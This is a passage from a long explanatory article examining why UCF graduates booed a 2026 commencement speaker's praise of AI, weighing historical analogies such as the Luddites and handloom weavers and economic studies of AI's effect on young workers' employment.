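Other complaints were about Caulfield, her examples and the event. Eletr called her a "corporate mouthpiece" and described the commencement as "unskippable, tone-deaf, ad-like", according to Greenberg. Viewers have to watch an "unskippable" online advertisement before they can see what they came for, just as the graduates had to sit through the speech before receiving their degrees.

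Eletr thought that praising Jeff Bezos and Howard Schultz to a class of artists and communicators insulted their efforts to change things. Pascual was milder, telling the Times that using Walt Disney instead of Bezos would have felt "generic" but would at least have shown that Caulfield knew she was speaking to artists.

Delaney thought a real estate executive was a poor match for the graduates' majors and plans. He told the Sentinel that her speech was full of "word salad, empty platitudes, and really had nothing to do with me", according to the Miami Herald. He also thought it showed a growing divide between how corporate executives and ordinary people feel about AI in everyday life. Fuentes asked News 6, "Why say that in a room full of creatives?" She conceded that Caulfield might not have expected the reaction, but was disappointed in her choice of words.

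Some of this was unfair to Caulfield. She praised theatre, music and art for their value to health and stressed communication near the end of her speech, so it was more relevant to the audience than Delaney remembered. Eletr's charge of advertising is also hard to support if taken literally. Eletr praised "boo-ers who refuse to take a check from the top 1%", but gave no evidence that anyone had paid Caulfield to promote AI.

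The charge is fairer as a description of how the speech sounded. Caulfield told stories about successful executives, presented AI as the future and spent much longer on its benefits than its drawbacks. Tyson, who said the crowd's mood turned when Caulfield reached AI, called that part "glazing", slang for excessive praise. Cominksy told Knight News that the speech was "out of touch with reality" and left many graduates "upset and not inspired". A commencement speech is supposed to encourage graduates, so leaving them upset would be a serious failing even if everything Caulfield said were true.

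Gansham, Eletr and Delaney all called Caulfield or her speech tone deaf, and Knight News said that many of the graduates it contacted agreed. A tone-deaf remark usually misjudges its audience, but it may still be accurate. Caulfield's sentence might have gone over better elsewhere. Jensen Huang's remark about AI drew cheers at Carnegie Mellon that weekend, though it also complimented the university.

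Eletr was the only graduate who rejected the comparison outright. She told Greenberg that the people who booed would be the next Industrial Revolution, and that it would be "humans for humans". She was calling for resistance to AI more than forecasting the economy, but her answer contradicted Caulfield's assumption that technology would bring the important changes and graduates would play a part in them.

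The complaints about Bezos and the speaker's background can't explain by themselves why the loud boos came only with AI.

### Pressure to accept AI

Strouble told Knight News that business people who favor AI were trying to "force a state of acceptance" on everyone else. Some UCF students had felt similar pressure from their university before Caulfield arrived.

In April, the student newspaper The Charge reported on a dispute over a new class, "The Art of AI". Some students feared that UCF was teaching them to use the technology at the expense of their technical and artistic skills, according to the Times. UCF's *New Art of AI course sparks controversy*, a one-sentence summary of the newspaper's article, says the students were in animation and visualization and were concerned about the role of AI in their studies. The School of Visual Arts and Design, which teaches the course, listed the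 article in its news on 1 May, a week before the ceremony.

The school had announced the class the previous summer as a core course in a new minor, Digital Art and Emerging Experiences. UCF (2025) described the minor as an online program open to students in any subject, with no entry requirements. Matt Dombrowski, an animation professor and the school's assistant director, said that "digital creativity is now part of your toolkit", whether a student was in business, engineering or art. UCF's *AI Courses and Certificates* lists hands-on work with AI tools and discussion of copyright, bias and the technology's social effects as part of the course.

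The class covered more than how to generate pictures, and neither description lists it as required for animation students. That weakens any claim that UCF forced it on them. But students who didn't take it could still worry about the school's direction. Teaching time is limited, and an animation student who wanted more drawing instruction could reasonably object to a new course on AI.

UCF's leaders saw such courses as a way to protect students' prospects. Jeff Moore, the dean of arts and humanities, said in UCF's *From AI to Digital Twins* that employers would demand "both technical fluency and human insight". In an essay UCF published in April 2026, a writing teacher said she wanted students who discussed AI in her class to feel that what they had to say as writers still mattered. She hoped they might then "feel a little bit better" in front of a blank page, so she evidently knew that some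 of them were discouraged.

Emkay Manfull, an 18-year-old graphic design student who had sworn off AI, told the Times that students had heard all year, from teachers and speakers and in classes, that they should take up AI or "fall behind". Manfull was in her first year and wasn't graduating, and the Times doesn't say whether she attended the ceremony. Her account is evidence of what students had been hearing at UCF, but it doesn't establish why anyone booed.

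The university's advice supports her account. On its AI website, UCF tells students that they "must embrace the inevitable changes" and become proficient with AI "so as not to get left behind". It repeats the saying that a person who knows how to use AI will replace one who doesn't, and suggests that students keep a portfolio of their AI work to show employers. Manfull was also right that the subject came up in many classes. UCF listed ten for-credit courses on AI, including one still in development, and six of the ten were in art, writing, English or philosophy.

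The same advice also warns students against depending on AI. UCF tells them not to use it for assignments unless an instructor has asked them to, and compares unrequested use to taking a forklift to the gym. The forklift would lift the weights, but the student would get no stronger without the struggle. This warning is close to the animation students' fear of losing their skills, and it resembles Pascual's view that the work itself has value. UCF applied the idea to learning, though, and expected graduates to use AI once they had jobs.

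UCF was therefore telling students to do their own work in class, but also to master AI because employers would insist on it. The two pieces of advice were consistent but easy to resent together. Olivia Malone made a similar but starker complaint about the University of Arizona.

Students could object to this pressure and still believe that AI will spread. UCF's phrase about "inevitable changes" conflates predicting that employers will adopt AI with telling students that they must embrace it. Caulfield's invitation to "play a role in making this happen" may have sounded similar to students who had heard that advice for a year. They had no say in whether companies built or bought these systems, and they had few ways to respond during the speech other than making noise.

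By October 2026, the news list of UCF's School of Visual Arts and Design described a "new art course" that helps students decide when to use generative tools. This may be the same class. If so, the school was by then presenting it more as a course in judgment than as preparation for an unavoidable future.

### Environmental harm

Strouble also told Knight News that AI was hostile to the environment and to "the livelihood of people living near data centers". AI companies train and run their models in data centers, which are buildings full of computers that use a great deal of electricity, and many use water for cooling. Manfull gave environmental reasons, among others, for avoiding AI altogether.

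Of the ten graduates in the table, only Strouble raised the environment in quoted remarks. Knight News wrote that the graduates it interviewed thought Caulfield's speech ignored the damage AI had done to the environment and the workforce, but its quotations from the other two don't mention the environment. Neither Strouble nor Manfull gave figures or named a particular data center. Their remarks show that the environment was among the students' concerns, but not how common that concern was in the arena.

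This objection would stand even if every graduate found a good job, because it concerns harm to other people. It disputes only Caulfield's enthusiasm. Comparing AI to the Industrial Revolution slightly supports the objection, because the Industrial Revolution ran largely on coal and polluted the towns around its factories.

### Disagreement among the graduates

Kajo, the film graduate, was the most relaxed about AI. In a text message to the Times, he called it "an extraordinary tool that will forever transform our world," which is close to what Caulfield had said from the stage. He acknowledged that some might think it naive to call any job safe from AI, but he was "still quite happy" about his chances for the foreseeable future.

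Kajo felt secure because he thought AI was "by definition" unable to create a real-life story that nobody has told before. Pascual also thought that AI lacked experience of life, but resented the people promoting it. The limitation may protect Kajo less than he thinks. A model has no experiences of its own, but a person can describe theirs to it and have it write the script. A film company would still need the person with the story, but it might need fewer of the people who usually help to tell it.

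Delaney stayed quiet during the booing, but he wasn't impressed by the speech either. He told the Sentinel that it was "like watching a car crash in real time". He had minored in computer science, so he had more technical training than many of the people around him. The Miami Herald reprint doesn't say why he didn't boo or whether he agreed with Caulfield about the Industrial Revolution.

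## The case for the speech and its argument from earlier technologies

Like Kajo, several commentators thought Caulfield was right about AI, although some also thought she had misjudged her audience. Others objected to the booing as bad manners, whatever the merits of the speech.

### The right message for the wrong crowd

The OutKick writer whose article Fox News carried made the case most directly. He wrote that AI was here to stay and that people would have to adapt to it to find work in many fields, so Caulfield's message was "really not bad advice". But he thought no one could expect applause for saying this to artists and future media workers.

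Lee argued in his column, reprinted by The Royal Gazette, that no speaker in 2026 could talk credibly about the future without mentioning AI. On this view, Caulfield could have avoided the boos only by leaving out the biggest change her audience was about to face. Someone choosing a first job or deciding whether to pay for a master's degree is better off knowing about such a change, even if the news is unwelcome.

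That is a good reason to raise the subject, but it does less to defend what Caulfield said about it. UCF had been telling students all year that AI mattered, and she added little that they could act on. Schlott, who counted at least 25 graduating classes that heard about AI that season, thought the talk of AI was timely but not very helpful, since nobody knows where the technology is going and students probably understand it better than the typical speaker. Jeff Shesol, a former speechwriter for Bill Clinton whose firm has written commencement speeches for technology executives, told Lee that speakers should admit that the road ahead is treacherous and avoid patronizing graduates. Caulfield called change "daunting", but then spoke as if history had already shown the fear to be misplaced.

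Lee also noticed that Jensen Huang had given Carnegie Mellon's graduates a similar message without trouble. Huang told them that AI was unlikely to replace them, but that someone who used it better than they did might. Lee wrote that Carnegie Mellon's alumni typically earn more than $100,000 in their first five years, about twice as much as UCF's. People with good prospects can more easily welcome predictions of upheaval.

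### Whether the graduates owed her a hearing

Fox 35 had its own Marlisa Goldsmith, the radio host Russ Rollins and the producer Kendall Beebe debate whether the students were justified in booing or "just being disrespectful".

The harshest critic of the booing was Paul Steidler of the Lexington Institute, a think tank. His *Shame on the College Delinquents Who Mock AI Commencement Speakers* is mainly about Eric Schmidt, but its argument also applies to Caulfield. He called booing a "swinish act" that wrongs both the speaker and the students who want to listen. He wanted civil discussion of AI, and he thought graduates should be optimistic because AI could help cure diseases and was creating good jobs. His example was data science, with median pay of $112,590, though such jobs are of little help to new graduates in animation or theatre.

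Steidler's point about other students is the strongest part of the case. A graduate who wanted to hear Caulfield had no other chance to do so in person, and families had come to enjoy the evening. But a commencement is a poor place for the civil discussion he wanted, because nobody in the audience gets a turn to speak.

Boston University faced the same problem in 2023, when graduates protested against David Zaslav, the head of the entertainment company Warner Bros. Discovery, during a strike by film and television writers. Some turned their backs or held up signs, and some joined organized chants telling him to pay his writers. Boston University's *A Lesson from BU's 150th Commencement* defended protest as fitting for a university committed to free speech, but regretted how far this one had gone. The UCF graduates were rude to Caulfield, but they seem to have done less. There were no organized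 chants, the loud booing ended within a minute or two, and they let her deliver the rest of her speech.

### Brad Smith's essay and its critics

The most thorough defense of Caulfield's general outlook came from Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, which sells AI products and runs many of the data centers behind them. In *AI, jobs, and the next generation*, an essay posted on Microsoft's blog on 9 June 2026, he called the boos at commencements "a powerful wake-up call for the tech sector".

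Smith took the graduates' side on several points. He wrote that people would insist on a say in when and how AI is used and that they were right to ask hard questions about their future. He described a visit to Princeton, where students had petitioned against a class jacket designed with AI and got one labeled "100 percent human". He also conceded that AI was automating tasks in entry-level jobs and that technology companies were under pressure to cut staff to help pay for AI.

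He still advised students to pursue a field they loved, master it, and add "AI fluency." He borrowed an exercise from a book by two LinkedIn executives, suggesting that workers list the tasks in their jobs and sort them into those AI can do, those a person can do with AI, and those only a person can do. He said anyone with nearly everything in the first group should consider different work, but he thought most people could hand some tasks to AI and concentrate on the rest.

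This is more useful than anything the reports quote from Caulfield's speech, and it respects the graduates' choice of subject. Critics mainly complained that Smith asked nothing of Microsoft. The Next Web's *Microsoft's president responds to the AI backlash with a 3,000-word essay* (2026) pointed out that he did not commit to slow AI deployment, protect entry-level roles or pay for large-scale retraining. Gizmodo's *Microsoft Exec Responds to Graduates Booing AI with Compelling Argument* summed up his message as "Get used to it." Carey (2026), in *Microsoft's President Has a Message for Graduates Anxious About AI*, credited Smith with engaging more seriously than most of his peers, but noted that Microsoft had cut about 15,000 jobs in 2025 and was leaving workers to adapt.

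The complaint is fair. Smith called for "shared responsibilities" and a broad public conversation that included students and unions, but he committed Microsoft to nothing specific. His advice can still be sound for an individual graduate, who can't set Microsoft's hiring policy and may well get a job by being good with AI tools. But it can do less for a whole class. If every animation graduate learns the same tools, none gains an edge over the others, and the number of openings still depends on employers.

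Smith also cited the history of photography. He wrote that the French painter Paul Delaroche declared painting dead after the camera appeared in the 1830s, but that photography pushed artists toward Impressionism and later movements. Carey replied that portrait painters did lose work and that artists took decades to reinvent what they did, which is little comfort to someone who loses their income in the next few months. Caulfield's argument has a similar weakness.

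### Caulfield's argument, step by step

Caulfield rested much of her optimism on what had happened after her own graduation, when the internet and cellphones were spreading. Her argument was roughly this:

1. Earlier technologies made people afraid for their jobs.
2. Those technologies ended up creating new companies and new work.
3. AI is like those technologies.
4. So the graduates should expect to gain from AI.

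She put this less bluntly. In Shibu's summary, she argued that AI would ultimately create new opportunities and industries, which does not mean that the people in the room would benefit. But she was responding to their fears about work, and hearing that other people would benefit eventually would hardly have reassured them.

### Luddites and weavers

The most famous people to fear earlier machines were the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machinery between 1811 and 1817. Their name now means people who dislike technology, so they seem like clear examples of a fear that turned out to be foolish.

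The historian Kevin Binfield disagrees. In *Writings of the Luddites* (2004), he writes that the Luddites were mostly skilled workers, and that they objected to employers who used machines to cut wages and make inferior goods. In Nottinghamshire they attacked wide knitting frames that produced cheap stockings, which were cut from fabric and sewn together instead of knitted whole. They also objected to employers hiring people who had not finished the legally required seven-year apprenticeship. Binfield says in Smithsonian magazine's *What the Luddites Really Fought Against* that they "were totally fine with machines". Many operated machines themselves, and the stocking frame was already more than 200 years old.

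Some of the UCF graduates had similar complaints. Lubin objected to companies using AI to replace artists rather than to work alongside them, and Pascual thought the results were worse. Many of their classmates had spent four years working with software. The comparison has limits, though, because Binfield doesn't think machines were the Luddites' biggest problem. War with France had closed export markets, and food was expensive. The attacks faded as trade reopened, food prices fell, some employers made concessions and the government sent in soldiers and spies.

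The handloom weavers are a better test of what a machine can do to a trade. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) begins its account with spinning, which machines transformed from the 1770s. The machines displaced people who spun cotton at home, but they also made yarn so cheap and plentiful that demand for weavers soared, and many former spinners took up weaving. From about 1780 to 1800, a weaver may have earned 40 shillings for a four-day week.

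Then weaving became mechanized too. These are Acemoglu and Johnson's figures for the British cotton industry, in old pence, of which there were 12 to a shilling:

| | 1806 | 1820 |
|---|---|---|
| Handloom weavers | 184,000 | 240,000 |
| Their average weekly pay | 240 pence | 99 pence |
| Cotton factory workers | 90,000 | 126,000 |
| Their average weekly pay | 121 pence | 124 pence |

The number of weavers grew while their pay collapsed, so job counts would not have shown the harm. Weavers earned a set rate for each piece of cloth, and as the rate fell they worked longer hours to make up for it. A parliamentary committee later calculated that their weekly income could buy 281 pounds of food around 1800, averaged across flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat, but only 103 pounds by the early 1820s. Few could switch to the new machines, because the factories had only about 11,000 weaving jobs in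 1820. Freelance illustrators and video editors also often work for a fee per piece, so AI could lower their incomes without reducing their numbers.

Power looms can't explain the whole collapse in handloom weavers' pay. In 1813 Britain had only about 2,400 of them and 212,000 handloom weavers, whose pay had already been falling for years. Weaving was easy to learn, so many people had taken it up in the good years, and the war disrupted trade. The machines better explain why pay never recovered. The weekly wage was down to 75 pence in 1830, and by 1833 there were at least 100,000 power looms.

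The economist David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labor, but two years later he added a chapter to his main book admitting that it could hurt workers. Acemoglu and Johnson think that his early optimism came from spinning, where displaced workers had found other jobs, and that the weavers' distress probably changed his view. Caulfield reasoned much as Ricardo had in 1819, expecting AI to work out well because the internet had.

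### Engels' pause

Workers as a whole did eventually do well out of the Industrial Revolution, and a defender of Caulfield could reply that the weavers were only one trade. But it took decades. The economic historian Robert Allen reports in *Engels' pause* (2009) that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages, meaning what workers' pay could buy, rose by only 12%. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

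Allen named the first period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in the 1840s. Allen argued that new technology made investment in machines and buildings more profitable, so the owners of capital received a growing share of national income and, for decades, most of the new wealth. They reinvested much of this income. Once there was enough capital to make full use of the new technology, around the middle of the century, wages began to keep up with output.

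Other historians dispute these numbers. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, corrects the rise in output per worker to about 39% and lists four estimates for wages over the same 60 years. The last column gives each wage estimate as an average per decade.

| Estimate of real wages | Rise, 1780 to 1840 | Average rise per decade |
|---|---|---|
| Charles Feinstein (the 12% that Allen quotes) | 12% | 2% |
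| Feinstein's pay data with Allen's price index | 18% | 3% |
| Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf | 35% | 5% |
| Gregory Clark | 46.5% | 7% |

By Clark's figures, there was no pause, and workers gained more than capitalists. Allen and Crafts both reject his wage series, but Crafts also rejects Allen's conclusion that labor's share of national income fell. Allen calculated that share by comparing wages with the prices of what workers bought. Crafts argues that historians should instead use the prices of everything Britain produced, including exported cotton cloth, which was getting much cheaper. Calculated this way, labor's share rises slightly, from about 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860, whereas Allen has it falling to 44%.

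Crafts thinks wages grew slowly mainly because productivity grew slowly. Steam power made little difference to the economy until after 1830, and the population was growing so fast that in earlier times the growth would have lowered real wages by about a quarter. He therefore warns against using the period as a model for what people now fear from AI, which is that a powerful technology will raise output quickly and its owners will take the gains.

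This weakens both Caulfield's comparison and her critics'. If Crafts is right, the Industrial Revolution shows neither that a great technology impoverishes workers in general nor that they gain from it quickly. Even Clark's estimate implies that an average worker's pay bought only about 7% more after ten years.

### New companies and lost newspapers

Caulfield's own example was the internet. Many in her audience had studied game design or web and social media, fields that would barely exist without computers and the internet. She could have strengthened her example by telling the graduates that earlier students had also faced frightening new technology, and that some of those students had gone on to invent these fields.

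But the internet also seriously harmed one of the professions represented in the arena. Newspaper publishers employed nearly 458,000 Americans in June 1990 and about 183,000 in March 2016, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Over the same period, internet publishers and broadcasters grew from about 30,000 jobs to almost 198,000, a gain of about 168,000 compared with the newspapers' loss of about 275,000.

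According to Nieman Lab's *There are now more Americans working for online-only outlets than newspapers* (2016), the online category includes many jobs unlike those at a newspaper. The bureau's count of internet publishers also covers web search companies, so a new programming job at a search engine could offset a lost reporting job in these totals.

Employment in internet publishing then kept growing, by 48% between early 2016 and mid-2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Internet publishing employment up 48 percent* (2020), while the number of newspaper publishers' workplaces fell by 10%. The internet also created many jobs outside publishing, such as in online shopping and software, so a comparison with newspapers alone understates the jobs it created. Caulfield was right that the internet produced a great deal of new work, though much of it went to different people with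 different skills.

There is also good evidence that new kinds of work appear over the long run. *New Frontiers* (2024), by the economist David Autor and three co-authors, compared job titles that the US Census Bureau had compiled over many decades. It found that about 60% of workers in 2018 had jobs whose titles did not exist in 1940.

This is probably the best single statistic in favor of Caulfield's optimism, but it covers 78 years and doesn't show how many of the people whose old jobs disappeared moved into the new ones. Autor and his colleagues also found that before 1980 much of the new work was in factories and offices at middling pay, while since then it has been mainly in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services. A graduate who believes that AI will create plenty of jobs could still reasonably wonder whether she will get a well-paid one.

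### How far AI resembles earlier technologies

Smith makes a calmer version of Caulfield's comparison. He classes AI with electricity as a general-purpose technology, the economists' term for an invention that comes to be used across the whole economy. He expects AI to be one of the most important such technologies of the next 25 years, displacing some jobs, creating others and changing many more.

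The label refers to how widely a technology spreads, which doesn't determine whether workers gain. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that this depends on what the technology does and on who has power. Workers tend to gain when a machine creates new tasks for people, or when cheaper products lead to more hiring in related industries, as cheap yarn did for weavers. They tend to lose when the machine mostly takes over tasks they already do. They also need some way to claim a share of the gains. Fewer than one in ten British men could vote before 1832, and workers had no legal right to bargain together. American graduates in 2026 have both rights, so they are better protected than the weavers were.

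AI might also differ from every earlier machine. In Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?*, University of Virginia economist Anton Korinek warns that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any mental task a person can, could leave few economic roles that only people can fill. Displaced spinners could become weavers because no machine could yet weave well. If AI could do the new jobs as well as the old ones, displaced workers could no longer count on moving into them, and the history of job creation would be a poor guide.

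The same article includes a more hopeful view from Autor and Johnson, who think AI could help people without a four-year degree do work now reserved for experts, much as nurse practitioners took over some of doctors' work. That might be very good for the country, but the graduates in Caulfield's audience had just earned four-year degrees. For example, a shop owner with no training would benefit from being able to make a decent poster with AI, but a new graphic designer would have one more competitor.

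### A society's gains and a graduate's first ten years

Caulfield's argument is weakest when it moves from society as a whole to the graduates. A technology can make a country richer over 50 years and still be bad for people who start work in the wrong decade. The long-run gains include benefits to people born after the change began, but today's graduates have only one early career in which to find a first job, build a record and pay back loans.

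The handloom weavers of the Industrial Revolution show how much the starting date can matter. Someone who took up the trade in 1780 had about 20 good years, while someone who started in 1806 saw the average weekly wage fall by more than half in 14 years. Joel Mokyr and colleagues, whom Acemoglu and Johnson quote, note that by many estimates British wages took longer than an average working lifetime to catch up with productivity.

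Caulfield's generation was luckier. If her online profile is right, she began work in 1990, just as newspaper employment peaked. Over the next decade or so it fell by only about a tenth, to 412,000. It then fell to 174,000 between January 2001 and September 2016, according to other figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Unlike reporters who started in 2001, those who started in 1990 had time to become established before the worst losses.

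The companies Caulfield praised fit this pattern too. Apple was founded in 1976, so it was not a product of the changes she described. Google was founded in 1998 and Facebook, now Meta, in 2004, about 8 and 14 years after her career apparently began. Someone of her generation who lost work to the internet early on would have waited a long time for these new employers.

New graduates have some advantages in a period of change. They have no old habits to unlearn, as Smith pointed out, and they can change occupations more easily than someone with a mortgage and 20 years in the same field. Some of them will surely do very well out of AI. The history Caulfield cited supports that, but it gives the rest of the class no particular reason to expect a gain within ten years.

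### How fast AI will spread

Smith's main reply to such worries is that people will have time to adjust. He told Axios in *Microsoft's Brad Smith on AI-era jobs* (2026) that the change would unfold "over 25 years, not two-and-a-half", and that even this would be a record speed for transforming an economy. He blamed some of the more dramatic forecasts on entrepreneurs, who can raise money more easily if investors think the future is close. Microsoft also has an interest in a calmer forecast, since it needs the public to accept its products.

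The usual precedent is electricity. The economic historian Paul David described how many factory owners first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and changed nothing else. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the work, which American factories did not do widely until the 1920s, about 40 years after the first power stations. A company that gives its staff a chatbot may be at the same early stage. It still has to decide who checks the output, who is responsible for mistakes and which jobs to redesign.

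Smith supported this view with Microsoft's estimates of the share of working-age people who use generative AI, 17.8% worldwide and 31.3% in the United States. He presented the American figure as low, but it means that nearly a third of working-age Americans were using generative AI three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. People could start using AI on phones and computers they already owned, whereas factories had to buy motors and wiring to use electricity. AI systems also kept improving quickly through the rest of 2026, so a company that found them inadequate one year could find them good enough the next.

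Some executives expect much faster change. According to The Next Web, the head of the software company ServiceNow warned that graduate unemployment could reach 30% within two years, and another Microsoft executive predicted that AI would eliminate white-collar jobs within 18 months. Both executives sell AI, so Smith's warning about motives applies to them, but he conceded that it is always possible that "this time will be different".

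The slow forecast seems more plausible for the economy as a whole, because organizations take years to change how they work. It is less reassuring for people starting their careers, because a company can leave a junior position unfilled without reorganizing. It can also cut staff to pay for AI before AI has done any of their work, and Smith acknowledged that some technology companies were under pressure to do so. A slow transformation would also delay the benefits Caulfield promised. On Smith's timetable, it would not be complete until that evening's 22-year-old graduates were 47.

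## Whether AI is reducing work for these graduates

Gansham, Strouble and Fuentes all thought AI was already taking work from people like them. Research from 2025 and 2026 supports part of that claim. Employment of people in their early twenties has fallen in the occupations where AI can help with the most tasks, mainly because employers are hiring fewer young workers. Economists disagree about how much of this decline AI has caused, and few have studied animators, journalists or video editors.

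### The figure in the local news

To explain the booing, News 6 cited a survey by the education company Cengage. The station reported that the survey included 1,000 recent graduates and that only 30% of 2025 graduates had been able to find full-time jobs, compared with 41% in 2024.

In its own announcement, Cengage Group (2025) used a narrower measure, reporting that 30% of graduates had full-time jobs "related to their degree". An English graduate working full time at a bank would probably not have counted.

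| Cengage's result | 2024 graduates | 2025 graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time job related to degree | 41% | 30% |
| Job in an unrelated field | 24% | 26% |
| Unemployed and looking for work | 20% | 33% |

At least 56% of the 2025 graduates therefore had a job of some kind. The drop from the year before may also be misleading. Cengage published its results on 9 September 2025, when most of that year's class had been out of college for about four months. It is unclear from the announcement whether Cengage surveyed both classes at the same time. If it did, the 2024 graduates had had an extra year to find work.

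The survey also provides little evidence about AI's effect on hiring. Of the employers Cengage questioned, 76% were hiring the same number of entry-level workers or fewer. They blamed AI (46%) about as often as a tight labor market (51%) or economic pressures (46%). Cengage sells courses and job training, so it benefits when people believe graduates lack the skills employers want.

### Unemployment among recent graduates

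The New York Fed, a regional bank in the US central banking system, has better figures. It uses government surveys to track people aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree. The latest quarterly figures when Caulfield spoke were for the end of 2025, when 5.7% of these graduates were unemployed. The underemployment rate, which counts graduates in jobs that don't usually require a degree, was 42.5%, its highest since 2020.

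Three weeks after the ceremony, the New York Fed (2026) reported that unemployment among recent graduates was 5.6% in March 2026, up from 3.6% in March 2019. By the third quarter of 2026 it had fallen to 5.2%, the lowest in more than a year, according to *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026), a report on the local news site FingerLakes1.com. Underemployment was again 42.5%. The job market was clearly worse for graduates than before the pandemic, but it did not steadily worsen as AI improved.

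Many of the fields in Caulfield's audience had high unemployment before generative AI could have caused it. In the New York Fed's February 2023 figures, based on surveys done before ChatGPT's release, the rate was 12.1% for recent fine arts graduates and 7.9% for those in commercial art and graphic design, according to Money. In the 2025 release, the rates were 7.0% and 7.2%, according to Allwork.Space, with English at 4.9%, communications at 4.5% and journalism at 4.4%. The earlier rates were probably so high because the pandemic had closed theatres and galleries, so the later fall is not evidence that AI was harmless.

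Skinner reported for SSTI, a regional innovation nonprofit, that fine arts was still among the three majors with the highest unemployment in the 2026 release, all at 7.7% or more. But these figures are slow to appear, and the 2026 release covers 2024.

Finding relevant work was an old problem too. The Art Newspaper reported in 2024 that 65.9% of performing arts graduates were underemployed. CBS News' *These college majors have the highest earning potential and lowest unemployment rates* reported that the figure was close to 64% in the 2026 release. By contrast, computer science graduates had 7% unemployment but only 19% underemployment.

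### Comparing more and less exposed jobs

Unemployment rates alone can't separate the effects of AI from those of a weak economy, so economists compare occupations by their AI exposure, which measures how many of an occupation's tasks current AI systems can do or help with. One common version gives a task a full point if a chatbot alone could at least halve the time it takes, and half a point if the chatbot would need extra software to do so. For example, an occupation with ten equally important tasks scores 5 out of 10 if a chatbot could halve the time for four of them alone and for two more with extra software.

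The best-known study to use these scores is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), first released in August 2025 and revised a year later. The study uses records from the payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at firms with records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure.

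The main comparison can be illustrated with 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI, and another 100 in the three least exposed groups, as of November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

1. By June 2026, employment in the more exposed jobs had fallen by about 11%, leaving 89 workers.
2. Employment in the less exposed jobs had grown by about 10%, to 110 workers.
3. If the more exposed jobs had kept pace, they would also have had 110 workers, so they were 21 short.
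4. Dividing 21 by 110 gives a shortfall of 19%.

About half of the 19% gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so the figure is not a count of jobs that AI destroyed. Slightly more than half of the young workers had started out in the more exposed occupations, so total employment for the age group fell by only about 2%. Employment across all ages in the sample rose by about 6%.

Employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups of occupations grew by about 10%, so a general decline in those occupations is unlikely to explain why younger workers lost ground. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI more easily replaces knowledge learned from courses and textbooks, which is most of what a new graduate has, than knowledge gained from years of practice.

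They also found that the shortfall came from reduced hiring, and that young workers in exposed jobs were not leaving or losing them more often than before. This may help explain why none of the graduates described losing a particular job to AI, since applicants cannot know about a position that a company decided not to open.

Like Lubin, the economists distinguished between AI that replaces people and AI that assists them. They used data from the AI company Anthropic, which classifies conversations with its model Claude by whether people hand over a task or get help doing it. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly handed over tasks, but did not fall in the same way where they mostly used Claude for help.

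### Other possible causes

AI's effects are hard to measure because it became popular amid other changes that could affect employment. Interest rates began rising in March 2022, technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily in the pandemic, and many office workers had stopped coming in every day. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore recalculated their results while holding other characteristics of the occupations constant. In this analysis, they compared the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the least exposed fifth, at firms with records going back to 2018.

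| What they held constant | Gap in employment growth, ages 22 to 25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Availability of remote work | 15 points |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points |

Higher interest rates discourage hiring by making borrowing more expensive, and they affect some occupations more than others. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to interest rates and has low AI exposure. If interest rates had caused the gap, comparing occupations with similar sensitivity should have shrunk it, but it hardly changed. The test may miss something, because the sensitivity scores come from before 2020 and mostly reflect goods-producing industries.

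To account for over-hiring, the economists excluded computer occupations, then technology firms, and found much the same pattern. They also checked whether exposed jobs were just returning to normal after a pandemic boom. Exposed jobs had gained about 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020 but lost that advantage by November 2022. They then fell roughly 17 points behind, which a return to normal can't explain.

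Differences in education are a harder problem for the study. Exposed jobs usually require a degree, and none of the least exposed occupations has more than 35% college graduates. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halves the gap, and with all three adjustments it is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. One explanation is that something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, hurt educated young workers in general. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that AI may harm these workers by replacing what college teaches, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect they want to measure. It is unclear from the data which explanation is right.

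UCF's graduates would mostly be competing for jobs that require degrees. In occupations where more than 70% of workers have a degree, employment of young people fell overall, and the change differed only modestly between jobs more and less exposed to AI. An arts graduate looking for such a job therefore faces a weak market, but the cause is less clear than it appears from the 19% figure.

For journalists, the most important rival explanation is falling media revenue, which the study addresses only indirectly. One of its methods compares different groups of young workers at the same firm in the same month. This removes the effect of lost advertising if a newspaper company cuts all its staff equally, but not if the newsroom is affected more than other departments. The results still pointed toward a decline in jobs exposed to AI, but they varied in precision and changed noticeably when the economists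 revised their data.

The industry codes the economists used to exclude technology firms also cover publishing, film and broadcasting. The pattern held without those industries, so a slump in the media can't explain the national result. But because they were excluded, the result could be correct for the country and a young reporter could still learn very little from it about the news business.

### Remote work and the studies that find little effect

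Several economists think remote work is a better explanation than AI. The New York Fed's *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (1 June 2026) estimated that remote work explained 64% of the recent rise in unemployment among young graduates. The bank's economists argued that managers find it harder to train beginners they rarely see, so companies prefer experienced staff. They compared jobs people can do from home, such as software development, with in-person jobs such as nursing. Between 2017–2019 and 2022–2024, unemployment among young graduates in the remote-friendly jobs rose by about one percentage point, while it fell slightly among workers aged 29 and over, according to Fortune (2026).

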